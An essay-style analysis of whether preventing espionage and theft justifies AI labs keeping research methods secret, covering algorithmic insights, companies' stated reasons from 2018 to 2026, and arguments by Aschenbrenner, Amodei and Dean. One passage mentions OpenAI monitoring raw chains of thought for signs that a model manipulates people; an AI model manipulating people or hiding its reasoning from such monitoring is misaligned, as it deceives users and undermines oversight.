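# Espionage and theft prevention as a justification for AI research secrecy

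## What an algorithmic insight is and how a lab can keep one

AI companies once published most of their research methods, but many now keep the important ones secret. One reason they give is to prevent espionage and theft. The argument is that rival states, above all China, soon obtain any method a company publishes or guards badly, and can use it to build stronger AI for economic and military ends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the bluntest versions of this argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted American labs to protect their methods as closely as the country protects its bomber and submarine blueprints. Companies have other motives too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on catastrophic AI risk, attributes the growing number of unpublished methods to commercial interests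 before raising misuse by malicious actors as a reason for further restrictions.

### What a lab has to guard

A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) has four kinds of asset that a thief might want: model weights, data, chip and data centre designs, and algorithmic insights.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They can be stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy. Some developers let anyone download their weights (open weights), while others keep them closed. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, explained why thieves want closed weights. He cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. A thief who has the file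 avoids those costs and pays a fraction of a cent to generate a page of text. Those models are old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Data covers the text, images, records and human ratings that a model learns from. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) treats it as an asset whose distinct risks of leakage and theft need their own protections. Hardware designs cover circuit specifications, the wiring between thousands of machines, and the software that spreads one job across all of them. They matter to companies that develop their own processors or lay out their own data centres.

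An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. This slightly shortens the definition in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes general public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change), unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. A new way of cleaning a collection of scraped web pages is therefore an insight, though the collection itself is data. These categories can overlap, because a method can be built into hardware and a stolen weights file can reveal some of the tricks used in training.

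The theft of chip documents shows that a lab's defences failed, but it is weak evidence that a training method reached a rival, and even weaker evidence that the rival could use it.

### Training, post-training and inference

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply.

Training insights change what a lab trains or how it trains it. A recent public example is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, released it openly with code. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's change from that weight's own recent history. Muon instead treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. It takes the running average of recent changes, X, scales it down, and repeats a short step, usually five times:

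X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

This evens out the update, so that it pushes with similar strength in every direction instead of mostly in the few that dominate. A final rescaling brings the update to the size AdamW would have used. A separate test, also titled *Muon* (2025), found that the method needed 48–52% of AdamW's computation to reach any given level of error. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have since adopted Muon for GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Advocates of secrecy worry about this flow of ideas to Chinese developers, which in this case required no theft.

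Post-training insights are ways to improve a model after pretraining, the expensive first stage. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the lab trains the first model towards answers that score well. RLHF did much to turn models that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions.

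Inference insights are about how to run a finished model. Some are engineering, such as better use of memory when a server handles many requests at once. Others are very simple. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added five words, "Let's think step by step", before a model's answer. The accuracy of one OpenAI model of the time rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. The added words did not help with commonsense questions.

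The classes overlap, and RAND lists this kind of prompting as an example of both post-training and inference. The classes are useful mainly for showing how much algorithmic insights differ. A secrecy policy that makes sense for a training method may be hopeless for a prompt that thousands of customers could discover by accident.

### Why an idea is harder to hold than a file

*Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because frontier weights are large, an intruder who tries to move the whole file has to send an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems can spot and block. These limits don't protect Muon, whose central step fits in a text message. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in the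 Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

An algorithmic insight is also hard to protect because it exists in many places. A company can keep weights on a small number of guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't do research that way. A new training method exists as code on several people's machines, in a design document, in messages between colleagues, in slides for management and in its inventors' memories. An attacker needs only one of these. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

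Some insights are too large for anyone to memorize. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. But they found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't count on its best ideas being this large. A rival also doesn't always need access to the lab. Outsiders could tell from companies' products that they had built models that reason at length before answering, even if the products didn't show how. A rival can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. This practice, known as distillation, requires neither the stronger model's weights nor the method used to build it.

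Aschenbrenner accepts that a short conversation could give away many of these secrets, but still thinks labs can protect them. Situational Awareness compares labs to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though, according to his informants, an hour's talk could wipe it out. He guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. The comparison is more encouraging about competitors than about intelligence services, which can bribe, threaten and bug people in ways that a rival trading firm generally can't.

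Stolen weights are useful immediately to anyone with the machines to run them, whereas a stolen method is useful only once someone with chips, data and capable engineers trains a model with it. The method can then improve every later model as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had learned the core of RLHF before its publication. That adversary would not have gained a finished model, but could have made each of its own language models much more useful. Insights are therefore worth most to well-equipped thieves, and large states are the best equipped, while a criminal gang might do better to sell them.

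### Withholding, compartmentalizing and securing

People who say that a lab "keeps its research secret" may mean any of three things. Withholding is choosing not to publish a result. Compartmentalization is dividing knowledge inside the organisation so that each person sees only what their work requires. It follows the need-to-know rule, under which access depends on a person's task, not their rank or curiosity. Securing a result is protecting it against theft, with measures ranging from encrypted laptops to background checks.

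An invented company in RAND's report, FrontierOrg, helps to distinguish these. Its training team has found a recipe for reaching a given level of ability with far less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, asks about it on Slack, a workplace chat service. A colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Suppose FrontierOrg has also decided never to publish the recipe. That withholds it from university researchers but doesn't stop an intruder in any one of those employees' accounts from reading it.

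FrontierOrg could instead compartmentalize the recipe without withholding or securing it. It would plan to present the recipe at a conference in the spring, and until then only the training team could see all of it. Dr. Chen would get a summary of the part that bears on her work. The laptops and passwords would be as weak as before. Or the company could rely on security alone, letting every employee read the recipe and keeping the conference date, but putting its effort into hardened machines, vetted staff and alarms for unusual downloads. That would make sense if it wanted to keep its head start until the talk.

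In practice the acts support one another. When fewer people know the full recipe, fewer are worth bribing, which is why RAND treats compartmentalization as the central principle of insight security. But RAND's five-step scale of protection introduces need-to-know sharing at the second step and reviews of what staff publish only at the fourth, so a lab could move partway up the scale and still publish freely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise lists limits on publication and defences against theft as separate needs, and suggests that labs and governments have probably neglected the security of algorithmic secrets more than that of weights.

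A lab can also withhold only part of its work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers can release basic results, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models or easy-to-use tools, and that each helps a different set of people. For example, a paper without code may be enough for an expert team but useless to an amateur.

Under American law, trade secret theft means taking valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. It becomes economic espionage when the taker intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that information others already know or can readily find out does not qualify as a trade secret. A company therefore gives up this protection when it publishes a method. If it withholds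 the method but fails to protect it, a court may not regard the taking as theft.

### The argument in four premises

For any particular insight, the security case for withholding depends on four claims, all of which have to hold:

1. The insight is valuable.
2. A state adversary (a government, or a group working for one, that tries to obtain a lab's secrets) could use it and would not soon find it alone.
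3. Withholding the insight would in fact keep it from that state.
4. The gain from keeping it away exceeds what everyone else loses.

The claim that algorithmic insights are valuable is easy to support in aggregate. RAND uses an estimate that better methods have roughly tripled effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it) each year. But not every insight contributes much to that total, and one that becomes obsolete within months is hardly worth guarding. The value of protecting an insight therefore depends largely on its shelf life, which is how long it gives an advantage before others find it or something better replaces it.

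Shelf life matters just as much to the claim that an adversary could use an insight but not discover it independently. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing about the misuse of published AI research in general, observed that publication most helps actors in this "Goldilocks zone" of skill. DeepSeek's use of Muon shows that a leading Chinese lab can apply a foreign method, but the skill this took also makes such a lab more likely to find the next one unaided. Whether a rival falls inside the zone depends on how far behind it is, and at what kind of work.

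Labs sometimes also defend publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument because they think researchers should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. That seems right for a government setting rules for every lab, but a company deciding alone still has to consider what its competitors will soon publish.

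Judging whether withholding an insight works requires evidence about what thieves have taken from AI companies, how well a lab can guard an idea against a determined state, and what scientists and governments achieved when they tried secrecy before. If the state gets the insight anyway, the public suffers the drawbacks of secrecy without any benefit.

The last claim requires a weighing that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly decline to do; they call the choice between spreading and controlling broad improvements "highly contested". Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out part of it, because their framework counts only security effects, and they warn that publication has other benefits, including economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian control of science. The outcome of the weighing depends on whether open research is itself a good defence, how much need-to-know rules reduce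 what the public learns, and how secrecy affects outside oversight and a lab's ability to hire. It also depends on who does the weighing. A lab that withholds a cheaper training method keeps it from commercial rivals as well as foreign spies, so the lab has a reason to find the security argument convincing even where it is weak.

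## How labs' stated reasons for secrecy turned towards national security

In 2018 OpenAI expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, but it named no country. By November 2026 it described protecting its technology as a matter of national importance. Other American labs' language shifted in the same direction. But when companies have held back particular pieces of research, the recurring reason has been competition. They have cited the threat from China mainly to argue for measures such as stronger security, export controls and government help.

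### Safety and competition, 2018 to 2023

The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings and found that the company had deleted a pledge to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" from the 2018 version. That year, OpenAI also wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it was still publishing most of its AI research but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

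The company did not define "security". In the Charter, it worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) without time for proper precautions, and it promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to the goal first. Its stated concern was safety rather than beating China. Yet Jack Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, attached the newly published Charter to written testimony for Congress that April and presented his recommendations as a way to "let the US lead development of AI". So OpenAI was already making the case for national leadership to politicians, though it had not yet used that case to justify secrecy.

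The Charter's forecast came true most visibly with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on tests ranging from the bar exam to sommelier exams, but leaves out its size, hardware, computing power, training data make-up and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

The company did not withhold everything it had learned. It described how it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, soon after the training run began. Its researchers trained far smaller models by the same method, with thousands of times less computing power, and fitted a curve to the results:

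L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training, and c is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. The constants a and b set how fast the rest falls as C grows. The prediction was accurate, but OpenAI plotted computing power with GPT-4's own total set to 1, so a competitor could see that the curve fitted without learning how big the run had been. Other labs learned that the results of a huge training run were predictable, which is useful to know before paying for one, but they didn't learn the engineering that made them predictable.

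OpenAI mentioned neither governments nor theft when it explained what it had left out. "Safety implications" might still include the spread of dangerous abilities to foreign governments, and OpenAI did list "proliferation" among the risks it foresaw. It also planned to show further details to outsiders who could advise on weighing competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency".

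### Rival states enter the argument

In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the world had to choose between authoritarian AI and AI led by the United States and its allies. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) summarised his four requests: security measures to keep the US-led coalition's lead, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and international bodies to set norms.

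Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quoted more of the passage on security, in which Altman called for companies and the government to work together on defences to stop hackers stealing "key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data". Algorithmic insights are intellectual property too, but both of his examples were files on servers. Publishing less research was not among his four requests.

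If anything, Altman presented secrecy as a habit of authoritarian governments, which he wrote would "keep a close hold" on the technology's benefits. He credited America's lead to a political system that had let companies, entrepreneurs and academics get on with research. The article was also lobbying. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

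Seven weeks later, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced that it would show users only a summary of the chain of thought of its new model, o1, which is the long text the model wrote to work through a hard problem before answering. For safety, OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the raw text for signs that a model was manipulating people. This meant leaving the text unpolished, and OpenAI did not want to show unpolished text to customers. The other reasons it listed were user experience and "competitive advantage".

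Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping others from training their models on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. OpenAI didn't mention rival states, though it would have been natural to do so, since a Chinese lab could train on that reasoning as easily as an American one.

Meta, meanwhile, cited American leadership in AI to defend the opposite policy of releasing its Llama models with open weights. In a March 2024 reply to a government consultation, Meta (2024) argued that if developers everywhere built on American technology, the country could "embed our innovation and values in the fabric of the AI revolution". The company conceded that releasing AI technology carried risks as well as rewards, and said it was not dogmatic about doing so.

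### What the companies asked for in March 2025

The companies' statements from March 2025 are the easiest to compare because they all responded to the same White House request for public input on an AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, the plan would define the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Any company that wanted something from the government therefore had good reason to present it as a contribution to that dominance.

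Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, warned that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. He wanted the government to share classified intelligence about threats from foreign states, such as "economic espionage by China", with AI companies. He also wanted friendly countries that host American data centres to guard those centres against the theft of model weights and chip designs. But he called the choice between open and closed models a false one, and argued that supplying open models to developers in those countries would strengthen the American position.

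Lehane also used China in a different argument, about copyright. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on any data they like while American companies have to respect copyright.

Anthropic (2025) gave theft a bigger role and tied it to export controls. The United States tries to keep the best AI chips from China. A trained model is the product of such chips, so a thief who copies the model gets much of what the controls were supposed to deny. The company argued that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could significantly harm the whole system of controls. It asked for classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, new security standards for the machines that train and run models, and technical standards for encryption that protects weights even while a model is running. None of these requests singled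 out research methods, although Amodei spoke publicly that same month about secrets only a few lines long.

Google (2025) came closest to citing national security as a reason not to disclose information. The company urged the government to oppose disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy products, or "compromise national security by providing a roadmap to adversaries". Google meant a roadmap for getting round a model's safeguards. This concern is about misuse, and it would apply even if no foreign lab learned how to train a better model.

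In a passage on patents, Google warned that foreign companies holding bad American patents could sue American firms and force them to hand over "highly sensitive technical information". It proposed a better way to challenge patents and did not mention publishing less. It described technical reports as an established industry norm and asked for more public funding of basic AI research.

Meta again argued the opposite in its reply. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a newsletter column from that month, quoted the company's claim that open source models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta feared that export controls on such models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. The columnist observed that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known.

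Labs could also cite national leadership as a reason for disclosure. When the administration published its plan that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* named two further steps as crucial to "securing American AI leadership": strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development.

### Delayed papers and tighter security

On 1 April 2025, less than three weeks after Google's submission, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and certain papers had to wait six months, so that the company could keep a competitive edge. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gave the same reason and added that papers likely to interest competitors now faced a stricter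 review.

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also described the company holding back work that showed its own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A foreign spy would learn little about building better AI from a paper showing that Google's models trailed their rivals, so embarrassment and commercial rivalry are more plausible reasons for withholding it than fear of espionage.

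These accounts are less direct evidence than a company document would be, and they all come from one newspaper investigation. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) noted that the investigation relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Scientists annoyed that they can't publish may interpret their employer's motives unkindly. Still, they were describing decisions about their own papers, and they gave the same explanation that OpenAI had given publicly for GPT-4 and o1.

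OpenAI's security measures are the best example of espionage changing how a lab works. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a July *Financial Times* report that the company had tightened its vetting of staff and limits on who could know about each project. OpenAI sped up this work after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quoted a person close to the security team as saying the episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". In 2024, American officials had warned technology start-ups that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their data.

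The episode is an odd justification for some of the measures, because OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had used distillation, which fingerprint scanners would not have stopped. OpenAI had also begun tightening security earlier. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* described the tightening as months in the making, and SiliconANGLE cited o1, which OpenAI developed in 2024, as an example of a project closed to most staff. The DeepSeek episode may have made an existing policy more urgent and easier to defend.

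### The argument in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the companies were openly divided over how to stay ahead of China. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that on 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build powerful open-weight models, but did not support a blanket ban. A day later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented wide access to AI as protection against a future run by a few companies and governments. In Axios' view, Altman was trying to side with both. In August an industry letter on open weights, which Microsoft (2026) posted, argued that American leadership would depend on "a strong, open ecosystem" and not on any single frontier model.

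In November, the *Financial Times* investigated foreign spying on technology companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that it took protecting its "technology, data and people" seriously and "as a matter of national importance", as quoted in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). "Technology" is broader than Altman's "model weights and AI training data" and easily covers algorithmic insights. But OpenAI was answering questions about its security, and in this statement it gave no reason for keeping research out of journals.

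Anthropic was more specific in the document it filed with the US securities regulator before its stock market listing that month. It wrote that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that state-backed groups and competitors might put pressure on its staff. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so the claim about past attempts deserves more weight than a statement to a newspaper. But the same legal risk encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, so the warnings about the future deserve less weight.

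### An extra reason for some kinds of secrecy

The table sets the main statements side by side. It includes those in which a company used national leadership to argue for openness.

| Document | Date | What the company withheld or wanted to protect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | 2018 | Some future research | Safety and security, undefined |
| GPT-4 report | March 2023 | Model size, data, hardware, computing power, training method | Competition; safety |
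| Meta's consultation reply | March 2024 | Nothing; it defended open release | American leadership, as a reason for openness |
| Altman's article | July 2024 | Weights and training data | Theft by hackers; an authoritarian lead |
| o1 announcement | September 2024 | Raw chains of thought | Competition; user experience; safety monitoring |
| Anthropic's submission | March 2025 | Models and weights | Theft by states |
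| OpenAI's submission | March 2025 | Weights and chip designs | Theft by states, above all China |
| Google's submission | March 2025 | Trade secrets; details of safeguards | Competition; misuse |
| Meta's submission | March 2025 | Nothing; it defended open release | Beating China, as a reason for openness |
| DeepMind's publication rules (press report) | April 2025 | Research papers, some for six months | Competition |
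| OpenAI's security measures (press report) | July 2025 | Weights and internal projects | Theft and copying by Chinese rivals |
| OpenAI's statement to the *Financial Times* | November 2026 | Technology, data and people | National importance |

In three of these cases, a lab withheld specific research from the public: GPT-4's training details, o1's reasoning and DeepMind's papers. The reasons included competition each time, but never theft by states. Companies bring up foreign theft when they discuss securing or compartmentalizing their technology, and when they want something from the US government. National security therefore became an additional reason for secrecy and did not replace competition. The full argument that labs should conceal their methods because China would use them came from individuals such as Aschenbrenner, who had already left OpenAI.

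Safety may have declined more than competition as a stated reason for secrecy. OpenAI cited it in 2018 and 2023, but Platformer noted that the word rarely appeared in the 2025 submissions. The columnist, who disclosed that his partner worked at Anthropic, thought the company was describing its usual concerns about dangerous AI as national security to get them past the administration. A month earlier, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In documents written for that administration, national security may have partly replaced safety as a reason for secrecy.

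A dozen prominent documents can't show how common any of these arguments was. Researchers would have to collect every model release and policy statement over several years and classify the reasons given, which nobody seems to have done. Even then they would miss a lot, because companies seldom announce a decision not to publish a method.

### What stated reasons show about motives

Companies choose their reasons to suit the audience. OpenAI spoke of humanity in its Charter and of American leadership in congressional testimony, to which Clark attached the Charter. In 2024 it warned newspaper readers about authoritarian states, then cited competitive advantage to o1's users. These statements could all be sincere, but a rise in talk about China might mean only that the companies were spending more time persuading politicians.

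A stated reason is also weaker evidence of a company's motive when it makes the company look good. A company gains little goodwill by admitting that it keeps research secret to stay ahead of competitors, so OpenAI's admissions in 2023 and 2024 are fairly good evidence that it had that motive. Protecting the country sounds much better, and a company might give that reason whether or not it had influenced any decision. The appeal to national interest also explains little by itself, since Meta drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry with China, and that conclusion matched the way it already released its models.

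Companies' actions are more informative than their stated reasons, though they are often ambiguous too. Vetting staff and restricting access cost money and slow research, which suggests that OpenAI does fear theft, but the same measures also protect it against Google. A better test would be how a lab treats people who pose little risk of passing secrets to China, such as vetted academics or government scientists. A company worried mainly about foreign states could show these people its methods under safeguards, while one worried about its market position would hesitate if they might talk to an American competitor.

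Even if the labs' motives were clear, we still wouldn't know whether the secrecy does any good. If DeepMind delays a paper by six months to stay ahead of OpenAI, DeepSeek also has to wait six months to read it.

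## The case for concealing research from rival states

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest argument for concealing AI methods from China in June 2024. He thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 and, soon after, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He expected superintelligence to decide military competition between countries, so he regarded the methods for building it as America's most important defence secrets. By June 2024, Dario Amodei had been keeping some of Anthropic's methods from most of its staff for about a year. Some people who want governments to halt frontier AI development also favour secrecy, for different reasons.

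### Why methods come before weights

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner called protecting algorithmic insights "arguably even more important right now" than protecting weights. He reasoned that the weights most worth stealing, those of AGI, did not exist yet, and that GPT-4's would do little for China without the methods used to produce them. But he thought researchers were already inventing the methods that would lead to AGI, so those methods needed protection against states years before the weights did.

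Theft of a method also does more lasting damage than theft of weights, because the method helps with every model the thief trains afterwards. It can even make up for a shortage of chips, since more efficient algorithms raise effective compute just as extra chips do. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls had tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese labs. He also assumed that efficiency improved by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. On those figures, one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out the export controls. A lead of n years in methods is worth this many times more computing power:

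10^(0.5n)

That comes to 10 times for a two-year lead and 100 times for a four-year lead, the range Aschenbrenner gave for the value of American labs' secrets if they could keep them.

The result depends heavily on the length of the lead. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default. If Chinese labs would have found the same methods independently six months later, the formula gives a factor of only 1.8, which is less than the effect he attributed to export controls.

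He also thought some insights might be worth more than any number of chips. Labs were running out of internet text to train on, and he believed they would need new methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on artificial data, to get past this "data wall", and that China would be stuck without them. Later events weakened this part of the argument. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that reasoning models, which OpenAI had developed first, reduced the need for new data. By then DeepSeek had also released a reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1. Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American labs. If it did so through its own research, secrecy would have gained America only a few months.

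The last step in the argument is that a company can't reverse the theft of a method the way it can change a stolen password. Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the damage would be permanent. He concluded that labs had to tighten security before anyone could show that a particular method was dangerous, because by then too many people would know it.

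The period his prediction covered ended in June 2026. It is hard to tell whether he was right, since a competent spy leaves no public record and the victim still has the method that was copied. The demand to act early also has a drawback. If labs must hide insights before knowing which ones matter, they will hide many that don't, and outsiders will have little evidence to challenge the labs' decisions.

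### What Aschenbrenner asked labs to do

Aschenbrenner believed that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He wanted labs to begin by copying secretive hedge funds: vetting the few dozen people who needed the details of a breakthrough, separating them from other staff and monitoring them closely. He thought private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage with these measures.

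He did not think they could resist China once its government made AI the top priority of its intelligence services. To withstand such an effort, he wanted all researchers to work in SCIFs, the sealed rooms in which American officials handle classified material. They would need security clearances, undergo regular integrity tests and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The National Security Agency or a similar body would keep trying to break in to find weaknesses. He argued that only the government had the expertise for this and the power to threaten leakers with prison. He cautioned that he couldn't fully specify the security AGI would need because he lacked access to classified work. Some of his other proposals, such as data centres cut off from the internet, would protect weights better than ideas in researchers' heads.

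One objection is that such measures would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replied that this is a tragedy of the commons. A lab that slows itself by 10% may lose customers to a less careful competitor, but the country would do better if every lab accepted the delay, since keeping 90% of the pace of progress as a national advantage is better than keeping none. He added that a sudden crackdown later would disrupt research more than a gradual one starting now.

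The point about competition is good and explains why a company might want the government to impose rules on everybody. The numbers are less convincing because they compare a world in which China steals everything at once with one in which it steals nothing. If the new rules slowed research by 10% but stopped only a few leaks, America could end up with a smaller lead than before.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

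Amodei had described a milder version of this policy on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. In a company of 1,000 people where everyone knew every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a spy". Anthropic, which then had about 150 employees, told only the people who needed to know about each of its "compute multipliers", design changes that made training more efficient and so had the same effect as extra chips. A fairly large number of employees could leak one multiplier, but very few could leak them all. Amodei compared this to the way intelligence agencies and resistance cells work.

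He acknowledged that Anthropic had not reached its goal of making an attack cost more than training an equivalent model. If a state's top priority were to steal the weights of Claude 2, the company's model at the time, he said, "They would succeed." He was unsure how quickly China could build a competitive lab from an American company's blueprints or code, but called the possibility one reason for Anthropic's focus on security.

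Amodei had also withheld ideas of his own. He showed his memo on the importance of computing power to only a few people, partly inspired by Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept early work on nuclear chain reactions secret. Amodei had been reading about Szilard when he wrote the memo.

By March 2025 Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal American labs' algorithmic secrets, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that "they may be succeeding", but gave no example. He asked for more government help against industrial espionage, but ranked it below export controls on chips, which he called the most important policy for American national security in any field. Aschenbrenner had ranked them the other way round, calling algorithmic breakthroughs a much bigger deal than the controls. Amodei reasoned that better methods make chips more valuable, because at any level of efficiency a lab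 with more chips can train a better model. The two positions are compatible, since a rival needs both chips and algorithms, but they imply different priorities for limited money and political attention.

### A forecast of spies and small groups

Dean (2025) tried to quantify the problem in *Security Forecast*, which accompanies AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a race between a leading American lab and a Chinese one. Dean took RAND's five-level scale for the security of weights and made a parallel one for insights. At the top level, a lab must have a 95% chance of withstanding an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people. The lab fails this test if the thieves get more than one kilobyte of the ten most useful kilobytes of information from the past month.

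Dean estimated that a thief would have to move about two terabytes a month to steal a model's weights. He described this as around a million times more than a kilobyte, which is about a paragraph of text, though his own figures make it two billion times more. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights out of an American lab in 2025.

Dean assumed that about 0.5% of employees with access to a lab's best insights were leaking them to the other side. He took this figure from the rate of spies among the top staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If each person has the same independent chance p of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among n people is:

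1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5%, this gives 99% for 1,000 people, 63% for 200, 39% for 100 and 14% for 30. The first figure fits Amodei's remark about a company of 1,000, and the last shows why Aschenbrenner wanted only dozens of people to know the details. But a foreign service chooses whom to recruit. If only 30 people know a method, it can concentrate on them, so shrinking the group reduces the risk less than the formula suggests unless the lab also watches them more closely.

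In Dean's forecast, American labs do little of this until it is nearly too late. About 2,000 people at the leading company have access through 2026. After China steals a frontier model's weights in early 2027, the government steps in and the number falls to 200, then to about 100 by the end of the year. The company can manage with so few people because AI does much of the research. Even then, it reaches the top level for insights only in 2028, mostly by having AI systems watch the staff.

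The dates and spy rates are Dean's assumptions. In anonymous polls he ran at workshops, security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most, but they also know more about it. Dean's expectation that labs were unlikely to change office and staff security much through 2026 already looks too pessimistic. OpenAI reportedly tightened its vetting and internal access rules in 2025, though that doesn't mean it could now stop a well-funded state.

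### Theft in simulated AI races

Simulation games provide another kind of evidence. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, between September 2020 and July 2024, and drew lessons from them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, the teams divide their research effort among projects and choose up to two other actions, such as passing a law or launching a cyberattack, without knowing what the others have chosen. They can also keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for money and for soft, hard and cyber power.

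Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was "one of the most common things seen in all games". Teams mostly hacked each other, but they also used older methods, such as the Chinese government bribing Chinese citizens who worked at Western companies. Late in a game, one side often led in research while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could wipe out the research lead in a single turn. These thefts often surprised the victims.

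In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, three facilitators listed what they remembered from the games and then grouped their answers, without counting the thefts. They had filled in reports after only 17 of the 43 games. All three had helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with a fourth colleague. The rules also encourage theft by giving every team a cyber power score and letting it act in secret.

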